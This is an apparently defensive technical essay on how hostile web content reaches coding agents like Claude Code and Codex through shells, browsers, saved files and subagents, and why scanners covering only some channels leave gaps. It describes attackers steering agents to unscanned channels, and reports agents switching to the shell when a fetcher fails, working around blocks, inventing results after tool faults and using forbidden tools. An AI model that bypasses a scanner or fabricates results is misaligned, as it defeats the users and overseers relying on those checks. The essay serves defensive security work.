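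A local browser makes its requests from the user's machine, so a decrypting proxy can inspect the pages. But the proxy may have trouble telling the agent's browsing from the user's, because the Chrome extensions work through the user's browser and login, and their traffic presumably looks much the same. WebFetch, by contrast, identifies itself in its requests. The proxy also inspects a page before the browser runs its scripts, so it can't examine the finished page that the model receives.

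### Tools offered by a web page

Websites can also offer tools of their own to an agent in the browser, through a system called WebMCP. A travel site might offer a tool that searches flights, for example, so that the agent doesn't have to find the right boxes and fill them in. It goes like this:

1. The agent opens the page, which supplies each tool's name, description and parameters.
2. These definitions enter the model's context.
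3. The model calls a tool.
4. The page handles the call, possibly within the user's signed-in session.
5. The tool's output enters the context.

In its June 2026 guidance for developers, Google warns of two kinds of attack. A malicious site can hide instructions in its tool definitions, a web version of the line jumping that Trail of Bits described for MCP servers. A legitimate site's tool can return text that an attacker planted, for example in a user comment.

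WebMCP tools are provided by the web page and don't need an entry in the client's list of MCP servers. A user could wrap every configured server and still encounter new, unreviewed tools on the next website. Pinning the tool descriptions would also be awkward, because people visit far more websites than they install servers, and few would want to approve a list of descriptions each time.

Google therefore addresses its advice to the people who build browser agents. Some of the measures work the same way every time:

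- **Size limits:** the agent rejects any tool response over a set number of tokens, which leaves less room for an elaborate attack.
- **Origin limits:** the agent interacts only with sites that are relevant to the task.
- **Confirmation:** the agent asks the user before it acts, and assumes that a tool changes something unless its description or annotations clearly indicate otherwise.

Other measures depend on a model's judgement. The developer can mark outside text with tags and instruct the model to treat it as data. Tags add little overhead, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can make planted text appear to lie outside the marked area. Encoding the outside text in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters, digits and symbols, prevents this but makes the text about 33% longer. Both methods work only if the model follows the instruction to treat the text as data.

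WebMCP also has an `untrustedContentHint` annotation, which marks a tool's output as untrusted. Google recommends mentioning the hint in the agent's system instructions and lists this among the deterministic measures. That classification seems too generous, because the hint protects the user only if the model acts on it. A hostile site also has no reason to mark its own output as untrusted.

Google also recommends classifiers that scan the page and its tool descriptions before any tool runs, and then each tool's output. If a classifier finds an injection, the agent should receive an error instead of the text, though an advisory like Trentina's may work better. Google's last safeguard is a critic, a second model that compares a planned tool call with the user's request, typically without reading the outside content.

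All of these checks have to run inside the browser agent, where a user can't easily add them. Neither Anthropic's guide to Chrome in Claude Code nor OpenAI's guide to its Chrome extension mentions WebMCP, so readers can't tell from them whether either product accepts tools from web pages or how it would check those tools.

### Shells

A shell runs other programs, and any program with network access can fetch content. Anthropic's permissions guide says that rules for WebFetch alone don't keep Claude off the network, because a permitted Bash tool can use `curl`, `wget` or another download program to reach any address. A short Python script can also fetch content, as can a test suite that downloads sample data.

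Much of the external text that comes through a shell arrives in commands that nobody thinks of as fetching:

- **Installing a package** brings in its code and documentation, and the installer may print messages that the package's author wrote.
- **Cloning a repository** copies every file in it, along with the messages that contributors attached to their changes.
- **Querying a service**, for instance through GitHub's command-line program, can print bug reports and comments by strangers.
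- **Running a program** can print an error that repeats part of a remote server's reply.

The model receives all of this directly as command output, whereas most WebFetch calls first pass the content through an extraction model. Nothing separates the program's own messages from the text it repeats, so the line "test failed" and a stranger's comment can appear one after the other in the same result.

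Commands normally run as the user, so they can use the user's stored credentials. For example, a Git command may be able to read private repositories without asking for a password. Claude Code's cloud sessions limit this for GitHub by keeping the user's credential on Anthropic's servers. The virtual machine holds only a short-lived substitute for that session, and a proxy attaches the real credential to GitHub traffic. This setup protects the credential but doesn't affect what the repositories contain.

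Claude Code's permission prompts cover only part of this channel. In Manual mode, `curl` and `wget` need the user's approval unless a rule already allows them, but a built-in set of read-only commands, including `cat` and `grep`, runs without a prompt. So the user might have to approve downloading a file but not the command that prints its contents to the model. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions instead of the user.

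The Monitor tool, which watches something in the background, is even harder to supervise. It can pass each new line of a command's output to the model as it arrives. It can also connect to a WebSocket, a connection over which a server can send messages at any time, and each text message becomes an event in the conversation. The user or the auto-mode classifier approves the connection before the messages arrive, so the approval can't take their content into account. A watch lasts five minutes by default and thirty at most, but the model can restart it.

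A decrypting proxy can inspect shell traffic if every program sends its traffic through it. Some programs ignore proxy settings or reject an unfamiliar certificate, so something outside them usually has to enforce the routing. Codex takes the simpler approach of keeping its commands offline by default. They then can't reach the internet directly, but the shell can still print files already on the disk.

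### Saved files and other delayed routes

Outside text can reach the machine before it enters the model's context. One tool can save the text to a file, and another can read the file an hour or a week later. A content check on the first tool's result may then have only a message that the download succeeded to inspect.

Codex's cloud service has this delay in its normal workflow. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts run with full internet access, and the agent then runs with access off by default. A setup script might install a package whose README contains a planted instruction. When the agent later prints the README to learn how the package works, the instruction enters its context even though it has no internet access.

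Browsers can save files too. Claude can extract data from a web page and store it locally, or save a screenshot as an image file, and Codex can download a page's assets from its in-app browser. A saved file's path may not show that it came from a website. A rule that treats web pages as untrusted and project files as trusted would then wrongly trust the file.

Claude Code also creates such files on its own. When a successful command produces too much output to fit in the context, the client gives the model a short preview and the path to a file containing the rest. It also writes the output of a background command to a file. A scanner that inspected only the command's immediate result would check the preview but miss the rest, which the model can read later.

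The usual tool for that second step is Read, Claude Code's file reader, which needs no permission in the project's folder. It gives the model image files as pictures, short PDFs whole, and longer PDFs in ranges of up to 20 pages, which the client renders with a separate program. For Jupyter notebooks, which combine code with its results, the model receives every cell and its saved output. Text planted in a saved output can therefore reach the model through a stranger's notebook, even if the notebook's code is harmless.

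A check on Read alone would still miss files that the model reads through the shell. The model can print files with shell commands, and on macOS and Linux the client omits its dedicated search tools by default and searches through the shell instead. File readers can also reach other computers. On Windows, a path can name a shared folder on another machine, and just looking it up may send that machine the user's credentials. In most modes, Claude Code asks for permission before it reads such a path, even if an ordinary rule allows Read.

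Projects can include a file called CLAUDE.md with standing instructions for the agent. When the model views a file with a command such as `cat`, Claude Code also loads any CLAUDE.md from a subdirectory that applies to that file. If an agent clones a stranger's repository into the project and opens one file, it may also receive the stranger's standing instructions. A scanner that checked only the opened file would miss them.

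Text can also reach the main model through another agent. Claude Code can start a subagent, which works in its own context and returns only a final result. If the subagent reads a hostile page, the page never enters the main model's context, but the subagent's report may repeat an instruction planted there. The main model has no record of the tool calls that produced the report, so a defender needs the subagent's own record to trace the instruction to its source.

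A network proxy could catch a planted instruction when the file first arrives, but packages and repositories usually travel compressed, so the proxy would have to unpack them and scan every file, most of which the model will never open. Checking files when the model reads them takes less work, but the check has to cover the shell as well as the file reader.

### How the clients compare

Claude Code and Codex have similar built-in channels, but their web requests often come from different places. This table shows each tool's channels and what an organisation's own network proxy could inspect if it can decrypt traffic.

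| Channel | Claude Code | Codex | What the user's proxy could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | WebFetch downloads the page locally; the model usually gets an extracted answer | Web search returns page content through OpenAI | Claude Code: the full page. Codex: only traffic with OpenAI |
| Web search | Anthropic's backend returns titles and addresses | OpenAI returns results, from its cache by default | Only traffic with the provider |
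| Browser | The user's Chrome, with its logins | The user's Chrome, with its logins, or an in-app browser without them | The page before its scripts run |
| Tools from web pages (WebMCP) | Not documented in the Chrome guide | Not documented in the Chrome guide | Page traffic, but not calls that stay in the browser |
| Shell | Can reach the network, subject to permissions and any sandbox | Network off by default | Downloads, if the program uses the proxy |
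| Saved files | Read tool and shell commands | Shell commands such as `cat` | Nothing when the model reads the file |
| Cloud sessions | Traffic goes through Anthropic's proxy | Setup scripts have internet access; the agent has none by default | Normally nothing |

Neither column necessarily applies to other clients. Cursor, VS Code with GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI also let a model run commands and read files, so content can enter through command output and saved files there too. Their web tools may work differently, and their behavior can change between versions. McCanna's test is a good way to check whether a tool running on the user's machine fetches pages directly. The tester asks for a page on a site that the machine doesn't otherwise contact, then looks for a direct connection to that site. If the page's content appears in the conversation without such a connection, it probably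 came from the provider's servers or a cache.

Tool names are less reliable evidence. Connected tools in Claude Code have names that start with "mcp", but so do some tools that Anthropic supplies. In Cowork, a part of the Claude desktop app, the shell is called `mcp__workspace__bash` and the fetcher `mcp__workspace__web_fetch`. Claude Code also lists its Chrome tools with the user's MCP servers, under the name `claude-in-chrome`. Calls to these tools wouldn't normally pass through an organisation's gateway, so someone who sorted a log by prefix could count unchecked pages as checked.

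## Why covering only some channels leaves a gap

Computer security specialists recognized this problem long before AI clients existed. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Users could write and run their own programs, so a hostile user could attack the system from inside. The Air Force asked a panel for a plan, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's conclusions. The panel thought that nobody could make a finished system secure by adding controls to it. It proposed building new systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

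Anderson sets three requirements for such a mechanism:

1. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that users can alter is worthless.
2. It must always run. If some programs skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus themselves, and the other two requirements apply to them too.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works.

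Honeywell's GCOS III operating system failed all three. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but a program had to call the operating system to read or write anything, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check turned off. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

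Anderson thought a machine of the same family could safely run a query system, in which users look things up in a database, as long as they had no way to write programs of their own. (He still worried about trap doors planted by the people who built it.)

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the second requirement complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They apply the principle to startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and say it requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request. They also advise designers to be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering an earlier decision, since the permission may have changed.

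Startup is easy to overlook. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that involved code running before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, the client read a project's settings before prompting the user to trust the folder, so code from a stranger's repository could run before the user answered. The client now waits for the user's answer.

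### The three requirements applied to a connected guardrail

A reference monitor looks up a permission, while a scanner estimates whether a text is hostile. Even with complete mediation, where it examines every text, a scanner would therefore miss some hostile ones. A better-verified monitor doesn't remove the problem. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor for agents' tool calls whose core has machine-checked proofs, and notes that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text that an attacker wrote.

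A wrapper or gateway always runs on calls to its own servers, but no connected guardrail runs on everything that enters the context. By Anderson's reasoning, WebFetch, the browser, the shell and every program the shell can start are therefore part of the security apparatus. A coding client with a shell is in much the same position as GCOS III, while an agent with one guarded search tool and no shell is closer to the query system.

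A claim of complete mediation can depend on the assumption that the agent has no other channel. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents ARM, a proxy that sits between the client and an MCP server and evaluates every call to that server. The paper claims complete mediation for ARM because its deployment model has "no alternative path". That is true of calls to the server, but if the client has a built-in shell, the agent can also act through the shell, where ARM doesn't evaluate what it does.

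How easily a guardrail can be tampered with depends on where it runs. In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) criticises safety libraries that run inside the agent's own program, because code in that program can skip the library or change its verdict without exploiting any flaw in it. A connected guardrail at least runs as a separate process. But if it and the agent's shell both run under the user's account on the user's machine, a shell command may be able to stop the scanner or edit the client's configuration. A gateway on a company's own servers is much better protected.

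The third requirement is the hardest to meet. People can review fixed rules, like those in the first layer of *mcp-airlock-crunchtools*, line by line, but no known method establishes how a classifier or a second model will respond to every possible page. A defender may be able to verify that the check runs on a given channel, but can only estimate how often it is right.

Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered decisions applies here too. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor for programs' requests to the operating system. The monitor sends unfamiliar requests to a model and reuses the model's decisions for the rest of the run. The model can also extend an approval to everything inside a folder, so the approval could presumably cover files added later.

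### The argument and its premises

The case against partial coverage is short:

1. External content, some of it hostile, can enter the context by several channels.
2. The guardrail checks only some of those channels.
3. The agent can use the others.
4. Therefore the guardrail gives no guarantee about what enters the context.

Any ordinary coding client has several channels for outside content, because it has at least a shell and a file reader besides its web tools. An agent that a developer builds from scratch may have only a single retrieval tool. People are more likely to undercount channels than overcount them, because saved files, error messages and a subagent's report don't look like web content.

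A connected guardrail is designed to check only the channels connected to it, but something else may check the others. Anthropic says tool calls in Claude Code and Cowork go through proxies that can inspect results before they enter the context, so the vendor may have checked a page that the user's scanner never received. This may well reduce the harm, but it doesn't extend the scanner's coverage, and the user can't configure the vendor's check or see what it missed in the scanner's log.

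The third premise is the easiest for a defender to make false, by removing or enclosing the other tools. It requires only that the agent *can* use an unchecked channel, however rarely it does. An agent that has used the scanner in a hundred sessions may use WebFetch in the next one. Anderson makes a similar point about the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers. When such a team fails, the system's security is still unknown.

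The conclusion is also narrow. "No guarantee" is compatible with a large benefit, and how large depends on numbers that the premises don't contain.

### A worked example

Suppose 90% of the hostile pages an agent reads go through a scanner that misses 5% of them, and the other 10% arrive unscanned. The share that arrives undetected is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1, or 14.5%. In general, if *s* is the share of hostile pages that go through the scanner and *m* is its miss rate, the undetected share is *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*).

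| Case | Hostile pages scanned | Miss rate | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scanner | 0% | – | 100% |
| Starting point | 90% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Better scanner | 90% | 1% | 10.9% |
| Perfect scanner | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Same scanner, no gap | 100% | 5% | 5% |

Cutting the miss rate from 5% to 1% removes only 3.6 percentage points, while closing the gap and keeping the old scanner removes 9.5. Closing the gap does more than perfecting the scanner whenever the unscanned share is larger than the miss rate. If an agent already sends 99% of its fetches through a scanner that misses 5%, improving the scanner is the better choice.

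These figures are invented and depend on generous assumptions. They count hostile pages that reach the context, whether or not the model obeys them, and treat all of them as equally dangerous. They leave out hostile text in packages, files and command output. The most important assumption is that the agent's choice of channel is unrelated to whether the page is hostile.

An attacker may be able to break that last assumption. A page can direct the agent to material that the agent will probably fetch with a different tool, and a website can block the guarded fetcher. Suppose a fifth of hostile pages come from attackers who can reliably steer the agent to the unscanned channel. All of those pages arrive undetected, as do 14.5% of the rest, for a total of 31.6%. If every attacker can do this, the figure approaches 100% however good the scanner is, because hostile pages no longer go through it.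 The size of the gap therefore depends on how readily agents change tools, which the next section examines.

The miss rate isn't fixed either. SC Media points out that you can learn little about a defence by testing it against a static set of example attacks, because real attackers adapt. If an attacker can rewrite a page until it passes, *m* is close to 100% for that page, and full coverage doesn't help. Closing the gap helps most against attackers who won't put in this much work.

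### Accidental exposure

There are probably many such attackers, which is the best argument for installing a scanner even if it covers only some channels. Most of the planted instructions that Google found on the public web were pranks, experiments or attempts at promotion. Their authors aren't targeting a particular user and don't know which fetcher will read the page. The assumption about the choice of channel is then roughly right, so a scanner with a 10% gap still stops 85.5% of the hostile pages in the example. For someone mainly worried about stumbling on a bad page, this is a large improvement for a few lines of configuration.

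Saltzer and Schroeder describe systems that lack real protection but have many features for preventing mistakes, so that any breach is probably deliberate. They think it would be wrong to claim that such systems provide any security. By that standard, a scanner that covers only some channels wouldn't count as security either. This seems too harsh, because a prankster's hidden note is also deliberate and the scanner may well stop it. But the distinction between preventing mistakes and providing security is useful, since a defence that works against untargeted text can fail completely against someone who knows about the gap.

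The benefit also depends on the user's behaviour staying the same. Because 14.5% of hostile pages still get through, a user who feels protected and lets the agent read seven times as many hostile pages ends up slightly worse off than with no scanner. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that concentrating on one protection mechanism can produce false confidence in the whole system.

### Whether the model's own resistance fills the gap

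Hostile text in the context does no harm if the model ignores it. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7 suggest that the model usually will (attacks succeed 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% with 100). If the single-attempt rate holds, an attack would succeed on about one in 1,000 hostile pages with no scanner, one in 6,900 with the partial scanner and one in 20,000 with the gap closed. All three risks are small for a user who seldom encounters a hostile page.

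Closing the gap still makes the agent about three times safer in this calculation, because the model's resistance reduces every figure by the same factor. This is an oversimplification, since a page that gets past the scanner is probably more likely than average to fool the model, while the unscanned pages include all the crude ones the model would easily resist. The gap may therefore account for less of the harm than its share of undetected pages suggests, at least until attackers target it.

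Repeated attempts matter more. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, about 9.5% of attackers would succeed within 100 tries. Anthropic's figure is lower, presumably because no version of an attack works on some tasks. The older Claude Opus 4.5 had the same pattern at much higher rates. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, attacks on it succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

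A scanner reduces the number of attacks that reach the model. If an attacker sends 100 hostile messages to an inbox and the scanner misses 5% of them, the model has to resist about five. If the channel isn't scanned, the model has to resist all 100.

Success rates also vary with the kind of tool. VentureBeat compares figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, all with the model's extended reasoning turned on:

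| Setting | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, single attempts | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Browser, share of all attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The safeguards come with Anthropic's own products. VentureBeat warns that developers who use the model through the API don't get them, so anyone building a client on it can't assume the browser figure of 0.5% applies. Opus 4.7's 0.1% comes from a general benchmark and doesn't describe any particular built-in tool.

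Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection evaluation it reports.

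On a general benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Opus 4.7 had a better record, but on a different test. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, says the new benchmark replaced the older one because Claude models had nearly saturated it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports success rates on the new benchmark of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

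So this objection is strong for someone who runs a recent Claude model in Anthropic's own software, but much less so for someone who runs a weaker model. Many clients let users change models with a single setting, and switching from a resistant model to Luna makes the unscanned channel far more dangerous even though the guardrail hasn't changed.

### Whether complete mediation is attainable

If nobody can achieve complete mediation, it may seem unfair to criticise a scanner for lacking it. Son's system is a good test, because its author set out to achieve it. Governed MCP is a gateway inside the kernel of an experimental operating system called Anima OS. (A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can reach.) Agents run as sandboxed code above the kernel, and each tool call passes through six layers:

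1. a check of the call's format
2. a check that the agent's trust level permits the tool
3. a rate limit
4. a filter for known attack patterns
5. a language model's judgement of whether the call is dangerous
6. a set of written policies

If the language model in the fifth layer is unavailable, the gateway denies every call. In Son's own test of 101 calls, the gateway stopped 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and also blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. With the fifth layer removed, it stopped only 10 of the dangerous calls. The fifth layer takes about a third of a second per call, while the others together take 11.3 microseconds.

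Son claimed in the first version of the paper that the gateway mediated all 123 paths from agents to the system, but withdrew the claim in the July 2026 revision. A rebuilt test found 59 paths, 43 of which go through the gateway. Ten others need no verdict because they only read descriptive information or touch nothing that the gateway governs. The remaining six reach resources without any check. They include operations for fetching data and receiving messages, which could plausibly bring outside text to an agent. Son plans to close these six paths in a later version.

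The system comes fairly close to mediating every action, but even on the 43 mediated paths, the gateway checks only the tool call, not the result. Son leaves output checking to future work and describes indirect injection through tool results as the strongest open class of attack. An agent's harmless-looking request for a web page could pass all six layers and return a page full of planted instructions.

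It also has trouble meeting Anderson's third requirement. The kernel around the gateway has about 194,000 lines of Rust, and Son excludes attacks on the kernel from the paper's claims. Anderson thought GCOS III, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to verify, and a line of Rust often compiles to several instructions. The language model in the fifth layer is even harder to analyse.

This is one person's project, tested mostly by its author, so it can't prove that complete mediation is impossible. The six open paths look fixable. But the author designed the system for this purpose and could read all of its code, and still published a claim of full coverage that was wrong. A user who adds a scanner to a commercial client has a harder job, since the vendor can add a channel in any update.

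*Kairos* (2026) runs the agent in a virtual machine whose only connections to the working folder, the network and the user pass through a monitor. Tool calls and scripts written by the agent reach the monitor as the same kind of event, so the design doesn't need a list of tools, and a new tool doesn't open a new path out. However, the monitor doesn't cover the virtual machine's own system files, which include the agent's installed tools and credentials.

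Saltzer and Schroeder write that their principles "serve best as warnings", and that a design which violates one needs a careful review to make sure the trouble is accounted for or unimportant. Son's revised paper lists the exceptions, which makes such a review possible. A user with a connected scanner can review each built-in tool in the same way. WebSearch returns mostly titles and addresses, so leaving it unscanned may be acceptable. Leaving a shell unscanned is much harder to justify, because it can download any page in full.

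## Why agents leave a guarded tool for an unguarded one

A scanner protects the user only when the model calls it, and a model may call another tool for ordinary reasons. The built-in fetcher may seem to fit the request better, the user may have named a different tool, or the scanner may return an error. A subagent may not have the scanner at all. All of this can happen without the model trying to avoid the check. It chooses tools to finish the task, and often nothing in its context indicates that one tool is checked and another isn't.

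### Names, descriptions and habits

When choosing a tool, a model can draw on the tool's name, description and parameters, and on what it learned about similar tools in training. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how models choose among tools that do the same job. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable web services, such as weather forecasts or translation, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Seven models each handled every request five times, with the list of services rotated so that each service came first once.

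A model with no preferences would pick each service 20% of the time. The share of a model's choices that would have to change to reach that even split averaged between 25% and 37%, depending on the model. For example, a model that picked one service 57% of the time and split the rest evenly would score 37%. For positions in the list, the share was 17% to 50%, because the models tended to favour tools near the top.

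The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely the tool's name and description matched the request, and small changes to a description could shift the choice. Further training one small model on text full of references to a single service increased its preference for that service.

All seven models are old, and larger models were less biased than smaller ones, so these percentages may well overstate the problem in current clients. But each of these influences works against a connected scanner in Claude Code. In Eric's trace, the connected tools come after the built-in ones, and the client normally holds back their descriptions, so at first the model can match the request against little more than a name. Anthropic may also train its models on the client's own tools, which would make WebFetch more familiar to them. A connected server's general instructions do load at the start, so a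 scanner's developer would do better to put "use this for every web page" there than in a tool description.

Agents choose the shell over the scanner for a different reason, which is that the shell works so well. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, gave four models either a shell alone or a shell plus seven dedicated tools, including a web fetcher. Models that were good with the shell did well with it alone, at a much lower cost, because they could combine several operations in one command. Adding the dedicated tools did reduce shell use. In this client, the shell's description also includes an instruction to prefer the dedicated tools for reading and searching files. Dedicated tools and an instruction to prefer them can therefore move calls away from the shell, but a capable model can still do most of its work there.

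### Instructions that name a tool

Sometimes the model has little choice because the request already names the tool. A user might ask the agent to run a README's installation command, which downloads a script. Or a team's CLAUDE.md file, written before anyone installed a scanner, might tell the agent to get the latest API documentation with `curl`. Both instructions are reasonable, but the people who gave them weren't thinking about the scanner. Anthropic's advice to get the unprocessed page with `curl` when a WebFetch answer is incomplete has the same effect.

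If the user has also written "always use the scanner", the model has two conflicting instructions. It may follow the more specific one, which is often what the user wants. The user may not notice the conflict, since the task succeeds either way.

Project files are harder to keep track of than requests because they persist and other people write them. A cloned repository can include its own CLAUDE.md, so a stranger's instructions can determine which tool the agent uses in that folder.

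### Subagents with their own tools

When Claude Code hands part of a task to a subagent, the subagent may have a different list of tools. If the scanner isn't on that list, the subagent fetches pages with whatever it has. Even if the scanner is on the list, an instruction the user typed into the main conversation may not reach the subagent unless the main model repeats it.

This cause has much less evidence behind it than the others. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026), a study of access control for agents' tools, mentions delegation to an agent with broader permissions as a case its proposed defence doesn't cover, but doesn't measure it. A defender can test a particular setup by having a subagent fetch a page and checking whether the scanner logged the fetch.

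### Errors, delays and thin results

In August 2026, security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Claude Code switched to the shell unprompted when its built-in fetcher failed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code by asking it to summarise a web page*. Rehberger reported this to Anthropic, which replied that the client was working as designed. In his paraphrase, Anthropic called auto mode a convenience that relies on a "best-effort" classifier and doesn't guarantee security.

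WebFetch isn't a connected scanner, but the user still loses its safeguards when the model switches to the shell. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) passes on a commenter's observation that the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. A scanner that looks only for planted instructions might therefore have found nothing.

Agents are persistent even when nobody is attacking them. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models in coding clients on 89 command-line tasks, first with no restrictions and then under two levels of security policy. The stricter policy blocked most of the internet, made most of the disk read-only and removed administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so a blocked request simply failed.

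On the 82 tasks with a known solution under the stricter policy, the agents stopped early in 2.4% of unrestricted runs and 2.7% of restricted ones. They persisted most against network blocks. Runs that hit at least one network block averaged 10.5 of them, while runs in which the agent tried something that needed administrator rights averaged only 1.4 refusals of that kind. The researchers also read 200 restricted runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on two of the tasks. They attributed 97% of the added cost to workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source or finding substitute data.

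This persistence is usually what the user wants. If one download site is unavailable, a good assistant tries another, and many of the agents' workarounds solved the task. But the same persistence also leads agents to bypass a scanner that has blocked a page.

Not every agent is this persistent. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that models tended to abandon tasks after temporary tool errors, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 often explained the failure away instead of trying a fallback. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tools, models successfully switched strategy after an error in only 15.3% of cases. That figure excludes unsuccessful switches, so the models presumably tried to switch more often. The coding agents may also have switched more because they had a shell, which can replace almost any other tool.

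Some clients encourage switching. Fan and colleagues' client detects repeated identical calls and reminds the model to change course. Memory can make the habit permanent. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) gives an example in which Mistral Large 4 chose the better of two database tools, which then failed by chance. The model wrote itself a lesson to switch tools immediately after a failure, even if the first tool had the better record. An agent with a note like that in its memory might stop using a scanner after one dead link.

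A slow scanner causes trouble mainly when the client times out, because the model then receives an error like any other. Timeouts are more likely with scanners that send each page to a second model than with scanners that apply only fixed rules.

A scanner can also return too little of a page. The model may then get the full page through another tool or invent what is missing. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that tool faults led to confident fabrication in 6–26% of runs overall and in up to 38% when the tool returned partial data. Agents that were refused outright tended to report the failure honestly. These results are a reason not to have scanners silently delete suspicious passages. A short note that something is missing would at least give the model a chance to notice the gap.

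An agent may switch to an unguarded tool even when the guarded one works correctly. In the version of *mcp-airlock-crunchtools* described on PyPI, `safe_fetch` fails when it detects planted instructions. The model may treat this failure like a broken link and download the same page with `curl`, which exposes it to the instructions the scanner detected.

### Warnings in place of errors

Trentina, the successor to that scanner, instead returns a structured warning that the server's behaviour is consistent with a prompt injection attack. The warning includes an instruction not to try the address with any other tool.

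To test Trentina, fatherlinux, who wrote it, built a harmless replica of the kind of site Rehberger had used and ran Claude Opus 5 against the replica in auto mode. In eight runs without Trentina, the model downloaded the payload in six and refused in two, and it never executed the payload. fatherlinux reports that with Trentina, the model didn't turn to the shell and downloaded nothing.

The result is encouraging, but this is a small test by the tool's own author. Zero executions in eight runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%, and fatherlinux, a product manager, expects that a more skilled attacker would get through. The report of the guarded result also omits the number of runs, so it is hard to interpret. The model skipped the download in a quarter of the unguarded runs, so one guarded run without a download would be very weak evidence that Trentina made a difference,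 while eight in a row would be strong evidence.

Even then, it would be unclear which part of Trentina caused any improvement. Adding it gave the model a different fetcher, a warning in place of an error, and tool descriptions with an instruction not to switch. Someone would also have to run Trentina with plain errors to isolate the effect of the warning.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison, though it covers ordinary tool failures, not security warnings. In one experiment, a coding agent called Qwen Code, tested with two Qwen models and six tasks, had to get data from a service that refused access. In some runs, the software serving the model added a note that retrying or changing the request wouldn't help and that the agent should tell the user what had happened.

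| | With the note | Qwen3-8B without it | Qwen3-32B without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reported the access problem | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Requests to the data service per run | 1 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Runs that wrote a file of invented results | 0% | 33% | 50% |

The figures are rough because the first column has only 12 runs, but they support fatherlinux's view that a clear explanation can get an agent to stop.

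But wording wasn't always enough. In another experiment, Woo and colleagues removed the failed call from the conversation and described the failure in the user's earlier message. Llama-3.1-8B then kept calling tools after errors it couldn't fix. Adding "Do not call any tool again" made no difference, and the model stopped in 0 of 60 cases. When they instead put a new user message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60.

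Guidance also worked better in a new user message than at the end of the tool's result for 10 of the 13 open models tested. This is a problem for connected scanners because an MCP server can write only its own result. Trentina's warning therefore arrives in the position that was usually less effective. The client or the software that serves the model could move it to a new user message. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and Opus 5 may well be less sensitive to where a warning appears.

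### What instructions can and cannot do

A user can also instruct the model in advance to use only the scanner. In a May 2026 study, Uppala measured how well models follow such rules under pressure. Uppala gave each agent a role, such as analytics, and permission to use only that role's tools. Each of the 200 tasks made a forbidden tool the obvious choice. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue an urgent refund.

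Three models attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, they received all the tools and no guidance. In the second, a system prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it, and checked each call again before running it. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

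| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy enforces the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't pick an option that isn't on its list. The allowlist helped every model, but by very different amounts that a user couldn't have predicted from the models' general ability. Its effect also varied with the task. Haiku never broke the rule when a harmless first step led up to a forbidden second one, but it did in 22% of the tasks where the user claimed special authority. A user might test an instruction on a few ordinary requests, find that it works every time, and still not know how well it works on other kinds of requests.

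These rates probably overstate what happens in everyday use. The tasks were adversarial, the models are small by current standards, and the main test forced them to call a tool even when declining would have been the right response. Uppala also ran a version in which the models could decline, using 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the allowlist in the prompt, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Haiku's result may partly reflect a general tendency not to call tools, since it also completed fewer than one in five of the ordinary requests that its permitted tools could handle.

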